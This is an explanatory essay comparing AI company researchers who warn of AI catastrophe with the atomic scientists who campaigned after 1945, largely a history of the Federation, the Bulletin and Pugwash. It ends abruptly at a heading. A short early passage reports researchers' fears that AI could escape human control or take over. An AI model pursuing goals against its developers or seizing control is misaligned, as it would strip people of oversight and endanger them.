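# Company-employed AI researchers and the atomic scientists as voices of warning

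## Who warned about the bomb, and who warns about AI

The atomic scientists were the scientists and engineers who built the first nuclear weapons for the United States during the Second World War, and the colleagues who joined them after August 1945 in a public campaign to control those weapons. About eighty years later, many of the people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are also warning the public about their own work. Nearly all of them work for a handful of companies. Journalists, academics and AI researchers often compare the two groups, usually to argue that governments should listen. How well the comparison holds depends on what each group knew, what its members stood to gain or lose, what they were free to say, and whether anyone else could check their claims.

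### The atomic scientists

The Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, grew out of a warning. In 1939 the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard helped persuade Albert Einstein to tell President Roosevelt that an enormously powerful weapon was within reach, and that German scientists knew it. John Mark Hansen, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, tells the story in *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* (The Atlantic, July 2023). Szilard's group at Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory set off the first man-made chain reaction in December 1942. The two bombs the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed between 150,000 and 220,000 people, by Hansen's figures.

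Some of the scientists had objected before the bomb was used. In June 1945 a Chicago group under the physicist James Franck urged military leaders to demonstrate it on an uninhabited site before using it on Japan. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) names Eugene Rabinowitch, a biophysicist and later the journal's founding editor, as the main writer of the group's Franck Report. Szilard then gathered between 70 and 155 signatures for a petition that never reached President Truman, according to Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment*.

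After August 1945, the atomic scientists mostly feared the next war. They expected rival states to race for ever more destructive weapons, and many saw world control of atomic energy as the only way to avoid this, as Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive* recounts. They also wanted civilians, not the Army, to run atomic research in the United States. Drueding's *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (2004) puts this aim at the centre of the movement.

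Three organisations ran the campaign. Manhattan Project scientists founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists in November 1945 and renamed it the Federation of American Scientists early the next year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Striving For A Safer World Since 1945*. Project scientists at Chicago started a journal, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in 1945, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2017). The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which the physicist Joseph Rotblat co-founded in 1957, brought scientists together to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. The members had mostly done their bomb work with government money and under Army secrecy, so their own independence is open to question.

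### The people who build frontier AI

Companies are building AI, whereas governments built the bomb. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) calls this a departure from nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, where the state was involved from early on. In 2023 firms built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*. Few people can do the most advanced work. In Brookings' *Researchers united*, one AI technologist guessed that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the article notes that the number has since grown. Standout researchers receive $5 million or more a year, which is consistent with such people being scarce.

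Their gravest warning is that humans could lose control of AI. "Alignment" means making a model pursue the goals its developers intend, and "superintelligence" means AI far more capable than any human. They fear that companies will reach superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment, perhaps through models that build better versions of themselves. Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catatrophe* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic and leads a team that stress-tests its models, publicly agreed with him. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that by late July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies had signed a statement asking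 the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. Other workers in the industry worry about more immediate problems, such as military contracts, lost jobs and privacy.

Prominent researchers also disagree. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown and that centralised control of AI is the bigger danger, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

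### Terms of employment and of access

A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the most capable general AI models. An insider is a current employee of such a company, and a former insider is a past employee.

Insiders usually receive part of their pay as equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to their value. They gain ownership of it gradually, on a vesting schedule, and normally lose whatever has not vested when they leave. A researcher promised $2 million in equity, vesting in equal parts over four years, keeps $500,000 and gives up $1.5 million if she resigns after one year. She still has a financial stake in the company after leaving, because the value of the equity she keeps depends on how well the company does.

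Two kinds of contract can limit what a company's AI researcher may say. A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing specified confidential information, such as the results of an unpublished safety test. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even on the basis of public information. A researcher bound only by a non-disclosure agreement could still call her employer's published safety plan reckless, but a non-disparagement agreement would forbid it.

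Compute is the processing power that researchers need to train, run and study AI models. Few organisations have enough of it to work at the frontier, and the United States and China together control more than two-thirds of the world's supply, according to Klyman and Piliero. An outside evaluator is an organisation other than the developer that tests a model or investigates an incident, usually with access that the developer grants and can withhold. TVW reported that the United States has a voluntary arrangement of this kind, in which developers let intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release.

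### The listener's problem

The people who know most about a dangerous technology are usually the people making it. IPS Journal's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it too* argues that tech workers can see risks before regulators, lawmakers or the public can. In Denver7's *AI industry leaders warn of existential threat*, Samuel Jay, who directs AI strategy at MSU Denver, gives the same reason for trusting laboratory scientists over politicians. But the people making the technology also have salaries, colleagues, contracts and pride in the product, and a layperson has no direct way to tell how much of what they say comes from knowledge and how much from these other influences.

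Mother Jones argues that the listener doesn't need experts at all, because three facts are enough: AI already surpasses people in important domains, companies keep improving it quickly, and no one knows how to keep its behaviour reliably in line with human goals. Anyone can follow the first two in the news, but the third is a claim about the state of a research field, and most people have to rely on researchers for it.

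A little probability shows what to look for in a speaker. A warning is informative to the extent that the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it is not. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, and hears a warning from someone who would warn 60% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. The warning triples the odds, from 1:9 to 3:9, and the listener should now put the chance at 25%. Now suppose the speaker profits from alarm and would warn 50% of the time even with no danger. The same words multiply the odds by only 1.2, and the chance rises to about 12%. The percentages are invented, but they show why identical sentences from two speakers can deserve very different weight. Four tests follow:

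1. Knowledge: does the speaker know the current systems?
2. Stake: does the speaker gain or lose by the warning?
3. Freedom: is the speaker free to say it?
4. Checking: can others check it?

A warning from someone who knows nothing about the systems is not evidence of danger, because that person is as likely to warn whether or not the danger is real. Insiders know the systems best, but they can understand today's model without knowing what a later one will do. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. According to Nautilus, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was later chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance of everyone dying as a result of superintelligence at about 50%. LeCun, who has had a comparable career, thinks the takeover risk is overblown, so experience inside a laboratory does not settle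 the forecast. The physicists' knowledge was limited in a similar way, and the Franck Report acknowledged this. In an interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, a former head of the Bulletin paraphrased the report as saying that the scientists knew more than almost anyone about the bomb's effects but did not pretend to be politicians.

A financial stake in AI can give people reason to exaggerate its risks or to play them down. The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023) reported sceptics' view that companies profit when people believe their products are more powerful than they are, and that talk of distant risks helps companies get ahead of regulation on nearer ones. An individual employee may instead have reason to play down the risks, since a slowdown could reduce the value of her shares. Economists call an act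 a costly signal when it would be too expensive for someone who did not believe the message. Drake Thomas, who works on risk at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Writing this took little sacrifice. Giving up the equity would be a costly signal, though it would prove only that he was sincere and would not settle whether he was right.

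Freedom to speak is the least obvious of the four. If researchers would lose their savings by speaking, an outsider can conclude nothing from most of them staying silent, and reassurance from people who are not allowed to criticise is worth little more. Such restrictions do not weaken a warning that gets out despite them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. An employer may also favour some warnings over others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped shape the language of the July 2026 employee statement, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signers may have meant every word, but the statement is poor evidence of what they would have written without the company's involvement.

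The other three matter much less when a claim can be checked. If an outsider can repeat a test and get the same result, it hardly matters who paid the person who ran it first. After Hiroshima, nobody had to take a physicist's word that the bomb worked. Warnings about an arms race were still predictions, and so are most of AI researchers' fears.

### How others have drawn the comparison

Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, made the comparison in May 2023, when the centre published a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he called for "the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the creation of the atomic bomb". He concluded from the history that these conversations should start early and that states,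 having cooperated to prevent nuclear war, could cooperate again. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported that he also likened the moment to the atomic scientists' warnings to the world about what they had made. These precedents are rather different, because the conversations before the bomb took place in secret among people still building it, while the public campaign came after two cities had been destroyed. Hendrycks himself soon became tied to a developer, as safety adviser to xAI, the AI company Elon Musk launched in July 2023, according to Time's *Dan Hendrycks*.

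Critics questioned both the comparison with nuclear technology and the motives of the people giving the warning. The week before the statement came out, Tim Wu, a former White House adviser, told The Washington Post that AI was doing clear harm but that he did not think anyone had yet shown it to be like nuclear technology. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype". Either criticism could be right without the other. The people warning about AI could be honest even if it is far less destructive than a bomb, and AI could be just as destructive even if their warnings were advertising.

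In August 2026 Michael Posner, who teaches ethics and finance at New York University, wrote about the Manhattan Project scientists in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (Posner, 2026). He describes them as people who understood the risks better than anyone, saw science advance faster than society could set limits, and felt powerless to impose any. He sees today's AI engineers raising the same alarm while they race ahead with their work.

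The physicists' record is less flattering than this suggests. In Scientific American's *This Year’s Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, Y Cooper, a mathematician who studies how deep learning works, points out that work at Los Alamos continued without a pause after Germany surrendered. Only Rotblat, she notes, left the project once the Nazi threat had ended. She offers him as a model for AI researchers, along with Lise Meitner, the physicist who refused to join. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, helped plan how to use the bomb for the greatest destruction and spoke against it only afterwards. The two groups are arguably most alike in having members who worried about what they were building and kept building it.

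The powerlessness Posner described fits AI researchers less well. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, treated them both as an expert community, like the nuclear physicists, and as a workforce. He observed that almost all of them were employees, but that their scarcity gave them bargaining power. In April 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. But Belfield wrote before the present AI boom, and stopping one contract is much easier than slowing an industry.

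Hansen sees a parallel in secrecy. The Chicago scientists fought the Army's control of information because they thought the public should make decisions about the bomb. Companies now make comparable decisions in private laboratories and executive suites, and he considers private ownership of scientific ideas a similar obstacle.

The most thorough rejection of the comparison appeared in the Bulletin itself. Klyman and Piliero grant that both technologies carry catastrophic risks and need scarce physical inputs, uranium or plutonium for the bomb and advanced chips for AI. They judge the differences more important. AI has no clear line between civil and military use, a released model is nearly impossible to recall, and development is spread over many firms and countries. Their argument is about how to control the technology, so it has little bearing on the scientists' credibility. But two of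 the differences they list do affect credibility. The private sector leads AI, which changes who pays the expert, and AI has not yet caused mass deaths, which changes what the public can see for itself.

Some of the resemblance is also deliberate. In Marketplace's *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI* (2023), the journalist Dylan Matthews said that histories of the Manhattan Project had become required reading among some AI researchers, and that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic described their own risks in nuclear terms. When they sound like the atomic scientists, they may be reflecting what they have read as much as what they have found. The physicists could point to Hiroshima. When asked in September 2026, Jay said the public would "probably" need a comparable shock before it took AI seriously.

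## How the Federation, the Bulletin and Pugwash worked

After Hiroshima the public was ready to listen to the atomic scientists, few of whom had political experience. Of their three organisations, the Federation lobbied the US government, the Bulletin published their arguments, and the Pugwash conferences brought together people from both sides of the Cold War. The Federation helped win a large victory in Congress within a year, then failed to achieve the goal its members cared about most. The influence of the other two is harder to trace.

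### The laboratories and the May-Johnson bill

The Federation grew out of associations that scientists formed at the bomb project's sites in Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and New York, at first with little contact between them. About 90% of the research scientists in these laboratories joined, according to J. H. Rush, the Federation's secretary-treasurer, writing in the Phi Beta Kappa honour society's magazine, The Key Reporter (1947). He was answering people who dismissed the associations as a juvenile uprising, and he pointed out that section chiefs and laboratory directors had joined too. Still, the activists were young. Only six of the 23 delegates at the Federation's Washington office in November 1945 were 35 or older, according to Drueding.

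Garisto (2021) recounts in *December 1945* that the atomic scientists shortened their message to the slogan "NO SECRET; NO DEFENSE; WORLD CONTROL!" They argued that other countries would soon learn to make the bomb, that no military defence against it was in sight, and that the only security therefore lay in international control of atomic energy. Rush called these "two facts, and a conclusion". Physicists had special authority on the two facts, but the conclusion also depended on how governments behave.

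The associations stayed quiet in public for two months because the War Department had asked for the greatest possible reserve. Then, on 3 October 1945, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill on the control of atomic energy within the United States. The War Department had drafted it, and President Truman supported it. The bill would have put a part-time commission in charge, with a full-time administrator and deputy to handle daily operations. The commission would have had custody of ores, plants, patents and technical information, and full power over research on any scale that involved splitting atoms or changing one element into another.

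The secrecy penalties caused particular anger. A scientist who broke the security rules could go to prison for ten years and be fined $100,000, according to Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill*. Drueding adds that the maximum for passing on information with intent to endanger US interests was thirty years and $300,000.

Opponents called this military control, but that was partly an inference, since the bill allowed officers to fill the two top posts but did not require it. Herbert Anderson, a physicist at Los Alamos, reported that colleagues in Chicago expected an Army man as administrator, a Navy man as his deputy, and part-time commissioners too busy to restrain them. Drueding does not think the bill was an overt grab for power. Critics had a stronger case about what the bill left out. It contained little on peaceful uses and made no allowance for a future international agreement, so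 they feared that other governments would take it as a sign that an arms race had begun.

### Why the senior scientists accepted the bill

Oppenheimer and two other physicists, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, endorsed the bill. They sat with Arthur Compton on the Scientific Panel that had advised the government on the bomb. On 11 October the three sent a telegram, meant for publication, that urged quick action and called the bill the product of "well-informed and experienced consideration". Oppenheimer wanted a law soon so that physicists could get back to work and international talks could start from a settled position at home. He also told colleagues at Los Alamos that the panel was working to improve the bill and that public opposition would do harm.

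The three acted out of trust in officials they had worked with for years. Oppenheimer told a congressional committee that he didn't know much about the bill, but that under it "a wise commission could operate with almost complete freedom". His younger colleagues worried that the commission might not be wise. According to a rumour that nobody has substantiated, General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, had described the bill to the panel aloud and left out the possibility of military control. Anderson wrote that his confidence in the leaders was shaken, and guessed charitably that they had never had the chance to see the text.

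Different experiences of wartime secrecy also divided the laboratories. Security rules had kept scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge from discussing their work across the project, and these scientists came out of the war suspicious of the Army. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer had insisted that cleared scientists be allowed to talk freely among themselves, and many there trusted him when he defended the bill. On 16 October the Los Alamos physicist William Higinbotham, later the Federation's chairman, wrote to Chicago that his colleagues had not reached agreement.

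Rank does not fully explain the disagreement, though. Compton was as senior as the others, but he refused to sign the telegram and testified against the security provisions. He still disliked the younger men's methods, and complained privately that "our scientific boys" had confused matters by going to Congress. People on both sides understood the physics of the bomb well, but they disagreed about how far to trust the government with it.

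### The lobby

The House committee tried to finish its hearing in one day, 9 October. It heard from Groves, the Secretary of War and two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, all of whom favoured the bill. Szilard brought copies of the bill to Chicago the same day, and the scientists there met that evening to discuss it. Szilard, the chemist Harold Urey and the physicist Edward Condon attacked the short hearing, and the committee agreed to a second day. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* reports that on 18 October Szilard and Anderson told the committee the bill would keep young scientists out of the field. Oppenheimer testified in favour but asked for an amendment to protect research.

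Meanwhile the associations pooled their money and began sending people to Washington. Rush describes scientists who had holiday due or could get leave arriving each week in groups of two or three from each site. They worked from a hotel, called on congressmen, spoke on the radio and corrected reporters' mistakes. By the end of October the four main sites had agreed to send representatives to meet senators three times a week.

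On 1 November eight of them met in a Washington hotel room and formed the Federation. Their founding declaration set up a governing council of whichever delegates were in the city at the time. This arrangement was unusual, but it suited people who all had jobs elsewhere.

The scientists knew they could not reach the whole country by themselves, so in mid-November they met representatives of about sixty national organisations, including churches, farm groups and trade unions. The meeting led to the National Committee on Atomic Information, which sent speakers and printed material through its member groups. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau, the General Federation of Women's Clubs and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of unions, all backed civilian control. In Hollywood, a citizens' group that usually put on programmes with many stars instead held several smaller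 meetings with prominent scientists, according to the Wisconsin Center for Film and Theater Research's *Fighting for Civilian Control of Atomic Power*.

Scientists lobbied for the bill as well. Two hundred people from Californian institutions, including Oppenheimer, wrote to the President and Congress to support it, describing themselves as private citizens. Compton had argued that scientists should present their political opinions this way, but the Federation's members mostly declined to. They thought that making the bomb gave them a special duty to advise on it. Drueding reports that the historian Alice Kimball Smith, whose *A Peril and a Hope* (1965) is the standard account of the movement, saw a risk that the public would stop respecting the facts if scientists drew opposite political conclusions from them and presented all those conclusions as science.

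In November Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and the Senate never took it up.

### Members and money

In January 1946 groups from the wartime radar, rocket and biological warfare projects, and from ordinary university laboratories, joined the atomic scientists in the renamed Federation of American Scientists. It had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to its own *Our History*, and about 3,000 at its height, according to *Nuclear Protest Movements*. Most of the bomb project's researchers supported the federation, but they were a small part of American science. Briggle, in *Federation of American Scientists*, puts the whole movement at roughly 3,000 people, a minority of the country's scientists.

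The Federation never had much money. At first it had one room and one secretary. Little had changed two years later, when, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Newsletter* (1948), two people ran the Washington office with help from a research secretary. In a typical month they spent about 80 hours collecting information on atomic weapons, the Soviet Union and related subjects, 40 on contacts with the press, 10 on speeches and conferences, and 20 to 40 on miscellaneous jobs, including seeking contributions. The executive secretary complained that they were continually losing good opportunities, especially in education, because they couldn't keep up.

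The same newsletter set out a choice about funding. The Federation could remain completely independent and live on its own resources, or become an educational body and grow with the help of donors, but it could not go on trying to be both. The National Committee on Atomic Information had already taken the second course. It was tax-exempt, and its leaflets encouraged people to write to Congress without telling them which bill to support.

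In 1946 Einstein announced the formation of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, a separate, small group of eminent researchers that raised money from the public. Its members believed that informed citizens would "act for life and not for death" (Mian, Prager and von Hippel 2021). That February, Higinbotham asked the advertising industry for help. Smithsonian Magazine (2023) traces this appeal to the failure of Oppenheimer's meeting with Truman, who later called him a "cry-baby scientist". But the younger scientists had been speaking to reporters and lay audiences since the previous autumn, so the meeting can at most have added to an existing campaign.

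By 1950, loyalty investigations and a lack of money had nearly shut the movement down. The Federation survived, with a budget of about $7,000 in 1969.

### The Atomic Energy Act

Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, who chaired a new Senate committee on atomic energy, introduced a replacement bill on 20 December 1945. His committee had spent weeks learning nuclear physics from scientists, with Condon as its adviser. The bill's first draft met nearly all the movement's objections. In January 1946 the Federation's witness claimed the support of more than 1,500 of the bomb project's scientists and engineers.

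On 16 February news broke that a spy ring in Canada had passed secrets, including some about the bomb, to the Soviet Union, and letters to Congress in support of the bill dwindled almost overnight. In March Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed an amendment creating a military board with the right to examine everything that came before the civilian commission. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, went to Washington and won the support of General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, for limiting the military's role. Hogness and Vandenberg rewrote the amendment so that the board dealt only with military applications.

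April brought a worse change from the scientists' point of view. The committee renamed the section called "Dissemination of Information" as "Control of Information", and made atomic information secret until the commission released it. Federation leaders decided to swallow their objections and push for quick passage. The Senate approved the bill on 1 June. In July the House passed it by 265 votes to 79, with 71 amendments, but a joint committee removed most of the substantive ones. Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946. The three versions compare as follows, in the accounts by Drueding, the National WWII Museum and Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*:

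| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | Part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy | Full-time civilian commission | Five full-time civilian commissioners |
| Military role | Officers could hold the two top posts | No formal liaison | Military Liaison Committee; the President can order weapons handed to the armed forces |
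| Information | Commission can declare any of it secret | Open unless restricted | Secret unless released |
| Heaviest penalty for leaks | 30 years and $300,000 | No more than under existing espionage law | Death |

The scientists had won civilian control. They had also objected to ten-year prison terms for breaches of secrecy, but the final law allowed execution for the most serious leaks. The new Atomic Energy Commission also inherited the government's monopoly of atomic research and development, which made it the main employer or funder of anyone who wanted to work in the field.

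### Who brought about civilian control

The Federation has always claimed a large share of the credit for the Act, and several historians support that claim. Stephanie Hinnershitz, writing for the National WWII Museum, argues that testimony and public pressure persuaded even Truman that his own bill conflicted with expert opinion. She cites a legal scholar who wrote in 1948 that the scientists had become "a major political factor" in the legislation. Donald Strickland went further in *Scientists in Politics*, a 1968 book that Garisto quotes. He thought the scientists' campaign might be the only sustained, organised political activity in history by scientists acting as scientists.

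Other accounts pay more attention to politicians. According to Atomic Archive, scientific opposition slowed the May-Johnson bill, and Vandenberg used a parliamentary manoeuvre to hold it up in the Senate. John Snyder, a senior official, listed the bill's weaknesses for President Truman. McMahon, whom Garisto describes as ambitious, gained a national issue and a committee to chair. Eisenhower's support helped weaken the military board. Briggle considers the civilian commission a major success for the movement but finds the Federation's effect on the wider control of atomic weapons hard to assess.

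The order of events suggests that the scientists played a large role at the beginning. The House committee had closed its hearings after one day, and reopened them largely because the scientists protested. Without that delay, the bill's other opponents would have had less time to organise. The scientists had less influence from February 1946, when fear of spies turned Congress towards secrecy and expert testimony failed to reverse this. They kept civilian control, which churches, unions, women's groups and at least one general also supported, but lost on secrecy, where scientists themselves were under suspicion.

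### The failure of international control

In March 1946 the scientists gained what looked like a workable plan for their larger aim, world control of atomic energy. A board under David Lilienthal, a public administrator, with Oppenheimer as its chief scientist, proposed that an international authority should control atomic energy from the uranium mine to the power plant. No country would then have a legitimate reason to run such plants alone. The plan also relied on "denaturing", adding contaminants to nuclear fuel so that it would work in a reactor but not in a bomb. Many scientists doubted this part, and a government committee concluded that denaturing might delay a determined country by less than a year. The Federation promoted the board's report anyway, and Higinbotham later said its members had gone out to ring doorbells with "the new bible".

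They soon lost control of the plan. Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present it to the United Nations. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries pledge to make no atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks within three months. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time. Nine of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic commission favoured Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland opposed it, and the talks produced no agreement.

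In September 1946 a committee of scientists from several countries, including the Soviet Union, agreed that they saw no technical obstacle to effective control. They deliberately left open whether it was politically possible. The commission declared a deadlock in 1948, and an arms race followed.

Lobbying had worked on Congress because congressmen answer to voters, whom the scientists could reach. They had no such influence over Stalin, and little over Baruch. Rush wrote in 1947 that the Federation's scientists had known from the beginning that the odds were heavily against an agreement. In that sense, the failure to reach one does not discredit their warning, which was about what would happen without an agreement.

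### The Bulletin

Rabinowitch founded the Bulletin with the physicist Hyman Goldsmith, and the Atomic Scientists of Chicago published the first issue in December 1945. Each issue had an editorial and articles on atomic policy, written for both scientists and the public. According to Drueding, circulation reached about 16,000 by the end of the first year. That was more than five times the Federation's peak membership, so the journal was clearly reaching people outside the movement. Only the movement's book, *One World or None*, did much better. This collection of essays, published in March 1946 for a dollar, sold nearly 100,000 copies.

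Some of the atomic scientists' published predictions could later be checked. In *One World or None*, the physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe combined public information with what they knew of the bomb project and estimated that any industrialised country, including the Soviet Union, could build a bomb in about six years. Groves was predicting a much longer American monopoly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, three and a half years after the book came out, so Seitz and Bethe's estimate was too long but much closer than Groves's.

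The Bulletin relied on subscriptions and donations, including money raised by Einstein's Emergency Committee, and was often short of funds. It had no owner with a commercial interest in atomic energy. Rabinowitch earned his living as a university scientist, so he did not need the Atomic Energy Commission's goodwill to remain editor. Physicists could publish unwelcome arguments there without first persuading a laboratory director. But secrecy law still applied to every contributor, and those who worked for the government could lose their jobs.

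Within these limits, the Bulletin could still inform readers about the danger of fallout. In 1954 a US hydrogen bomb test spread radioactive debris over a wide area of the Pacific, and the Commission was slow to say how far the danger extended. In February 1955 the physicist Ralph Lapp, who had worked on the bomb project, published an article in the Bulletin on the damage fallout could do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Fall-Out* (1955) reported that the Commission released its own detailed account on 15 February, just after the article appeared. The timing does not prove that Lapp forced the release, but he had shown that someone with the right training could work out the danger from unclassified information alone, and readers could then compare his conclusions with the official ones.

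The Bulletin's best-known product is the Doomsday Clock, which the artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to a bomb project physicist, drew for the cover of the June 1947 issue. She set it at seven minutes to midnight because that looked right on the page. After the Soviet test of 1949, Rabinowitch moved the hand to three minutes to midnight, and for more than two decades he decided its position himself. In 1953, after both countries had tested thermonuclear devices, he moved it to two minutes. The clock has brought the atomic scientists' warning to more people than any of their articles. Its setting is the judgement of informed people, not a measurement, and nobody can check it as they could check the forecast by Seitz and Bethe or Lapp's work on fallout.

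### Rotblat and the manifesto

Pugwash owed much to Rotblat, who was born in Poland and joined Los Alamos in early 1944 as part of the British team. He later said he went because he feared Germany would build the bomb first and believed that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using it. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up a serious attempt, and he asked to leave. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He cleared himself, but he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so they could not consider his reasons at the time. Rotblat published his account in the Bulletin in 1985, and parts of it rest on his memory alone.

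He moved into medical physics and spent most of his career at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, where his income did not depend on weapons work. After the 1954 hydrogen bomb test, he analysed Japanese data on the fallout and concluded that the bomb had released far more radioactivity than officials had implied. He discussed this with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was planning a statement by leading scientists from both sides of the Cold War.

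Einstein signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto in April 1955, days before he died, and Russell released it in London on 9 July with Rotblat in the chair. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and that agreements not to use them would not hold once a war had begun. It therefore asked governments to renounce war itself and called on scientists to meet and assess the danger. Nine of the eleven signatories had already won Nobel Prizes, and Rotblat would win one later. Russell had deliberately included people of different politics, among them Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French communist, so that readers could not easily dismiss the statement as one side's propaganda.

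### The Pugwash conferences

Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist who had made his fortune in Cleveland, offered to pay for the scientists' meeting if it took place in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village where he was born. Twenty-two participants from ten countries, including seven from the United States and three from the Soviet Union, met there in July 1957. Rabinowitch and Szilard came, as did Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a Soviet physicist who had attended the failed atomic talks at the United Nations. The participants discussed the hazards of radiation, the control of nuclear weapons and the responsibilities of scientists.

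Eaton's support was useful but awkward. He campaigned openly for better relations with the Soviet Union, which gave him the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, and American critics used his involvement to attack the conferences. The organisers came to worry that he was using the meetings to promote his own views, and found other funders for later meetings. His case shows that a donor can damage the credibility of independent experts even when he has no product to sell.

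Participants came to Pugwash meetings as individuals and did not represent their governments. The meetings were private, and the organisers asked people not to quote one another afterwards. A physicist could therefore try out a proposal that no diplomat could make without committing his country, and could drop it if the other side found a flaw. However, outsiders could not see who had said what.

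The participants were also not equally free. Soviet scientists could not travel without official permission, and Western participants had to assume that the Soviets reported back to their government. This made it harder to hear independent opinions but helped get ideas to the Soviet leadership. Some American participants had access to their country's leaders too. Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow conference in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later.

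### Did Pugwash help bring about the test ban?

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Supporters of Pugwash often list it among the conferences' achievements. The best evidence for this is a joint proposal by American and Soviet scientists at the London conference in September 1962 for sealed, automatic seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes". The hardest problem in a complete ban was telling small underground explosions from natural tremors. Western governments wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, which Soviet leaders called spying, and the stations would reduce the need for visits. In December the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told Kennedy he would accept a few of them, along with two or three inspections a year.

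A superpower did adopt an idea from a Pugwash meeting in its negotiating position, but that idea did not produce the treaty. The governments could not agree on the number of inspections, so they eventually left underground tests out. President Eisenhower had suggested such a limited ban in 1959, and the United States and Britain had put forward a draft in August 1962, before the London conference met.

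Historians divide the credit differently. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), argues for the scientists' influence. Outsiders found the Soviet system hard to enter, he says, but an idea that reached the top through trusted Soviet scientists could change policy quickly because few other institutions could block it. Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), emphasises public protest against fallout, which made testing politically damaging for Western governments and embarrassing for the Soviet one. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-founder of an American anti-nuclear group, also carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Accounts centred on the two leaders start with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both men and made them seek an agreement they could reach soon.

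These explanations can all be partly right, but protest and high politics account for the treaty's final terms better than Pugwash does. The treaty stopped the tests that spread fallout, which the protesters feared most, but let the weapons programmes continue testing underground. Pugwash's scientists had worked hardest on how to verify a complete ban, and the three governments reached agreement by setting that question aside.

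## How independent the atomic scientists were

The atomic scientists were fairly independent for only about a year after the autumn of 1945, though people who hold them up as a model for AI researchers often picture them as free experts with no commercial interests. During the war they had worked for the Army, which classified what they wrote. After 1947 university physics came to rely on military and atomic energy funding, and physicists who spoke out could lose the security clearances their jobs required.

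### Employees under secrecy

Universities formally employed many of the bomb project's scientists. The University of Chicago ran the Metallurgical Laboratory and the University of California ran Los Alamos, both under Army contracts. The Army funded the work, decided who could enter, and limited what scientists could share between laboratories. In April 1945, as Garisto recounts, Franck wrote that the secrecy rules would "become intolerable" if they brought scientists' consciences into conflict with their oath.

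Wartime secrecy kept the atomic scientists from protesting publicly, even if they resigned. Condon left Los Alamos in 1943 after about six weeks as its associate director, largely because he objected to the security rules, but he could not tell the public why. Those who stayed could protest only to people with clearance, so they had to appeal to the officials whose decisions they opposed.

### The Franck Report

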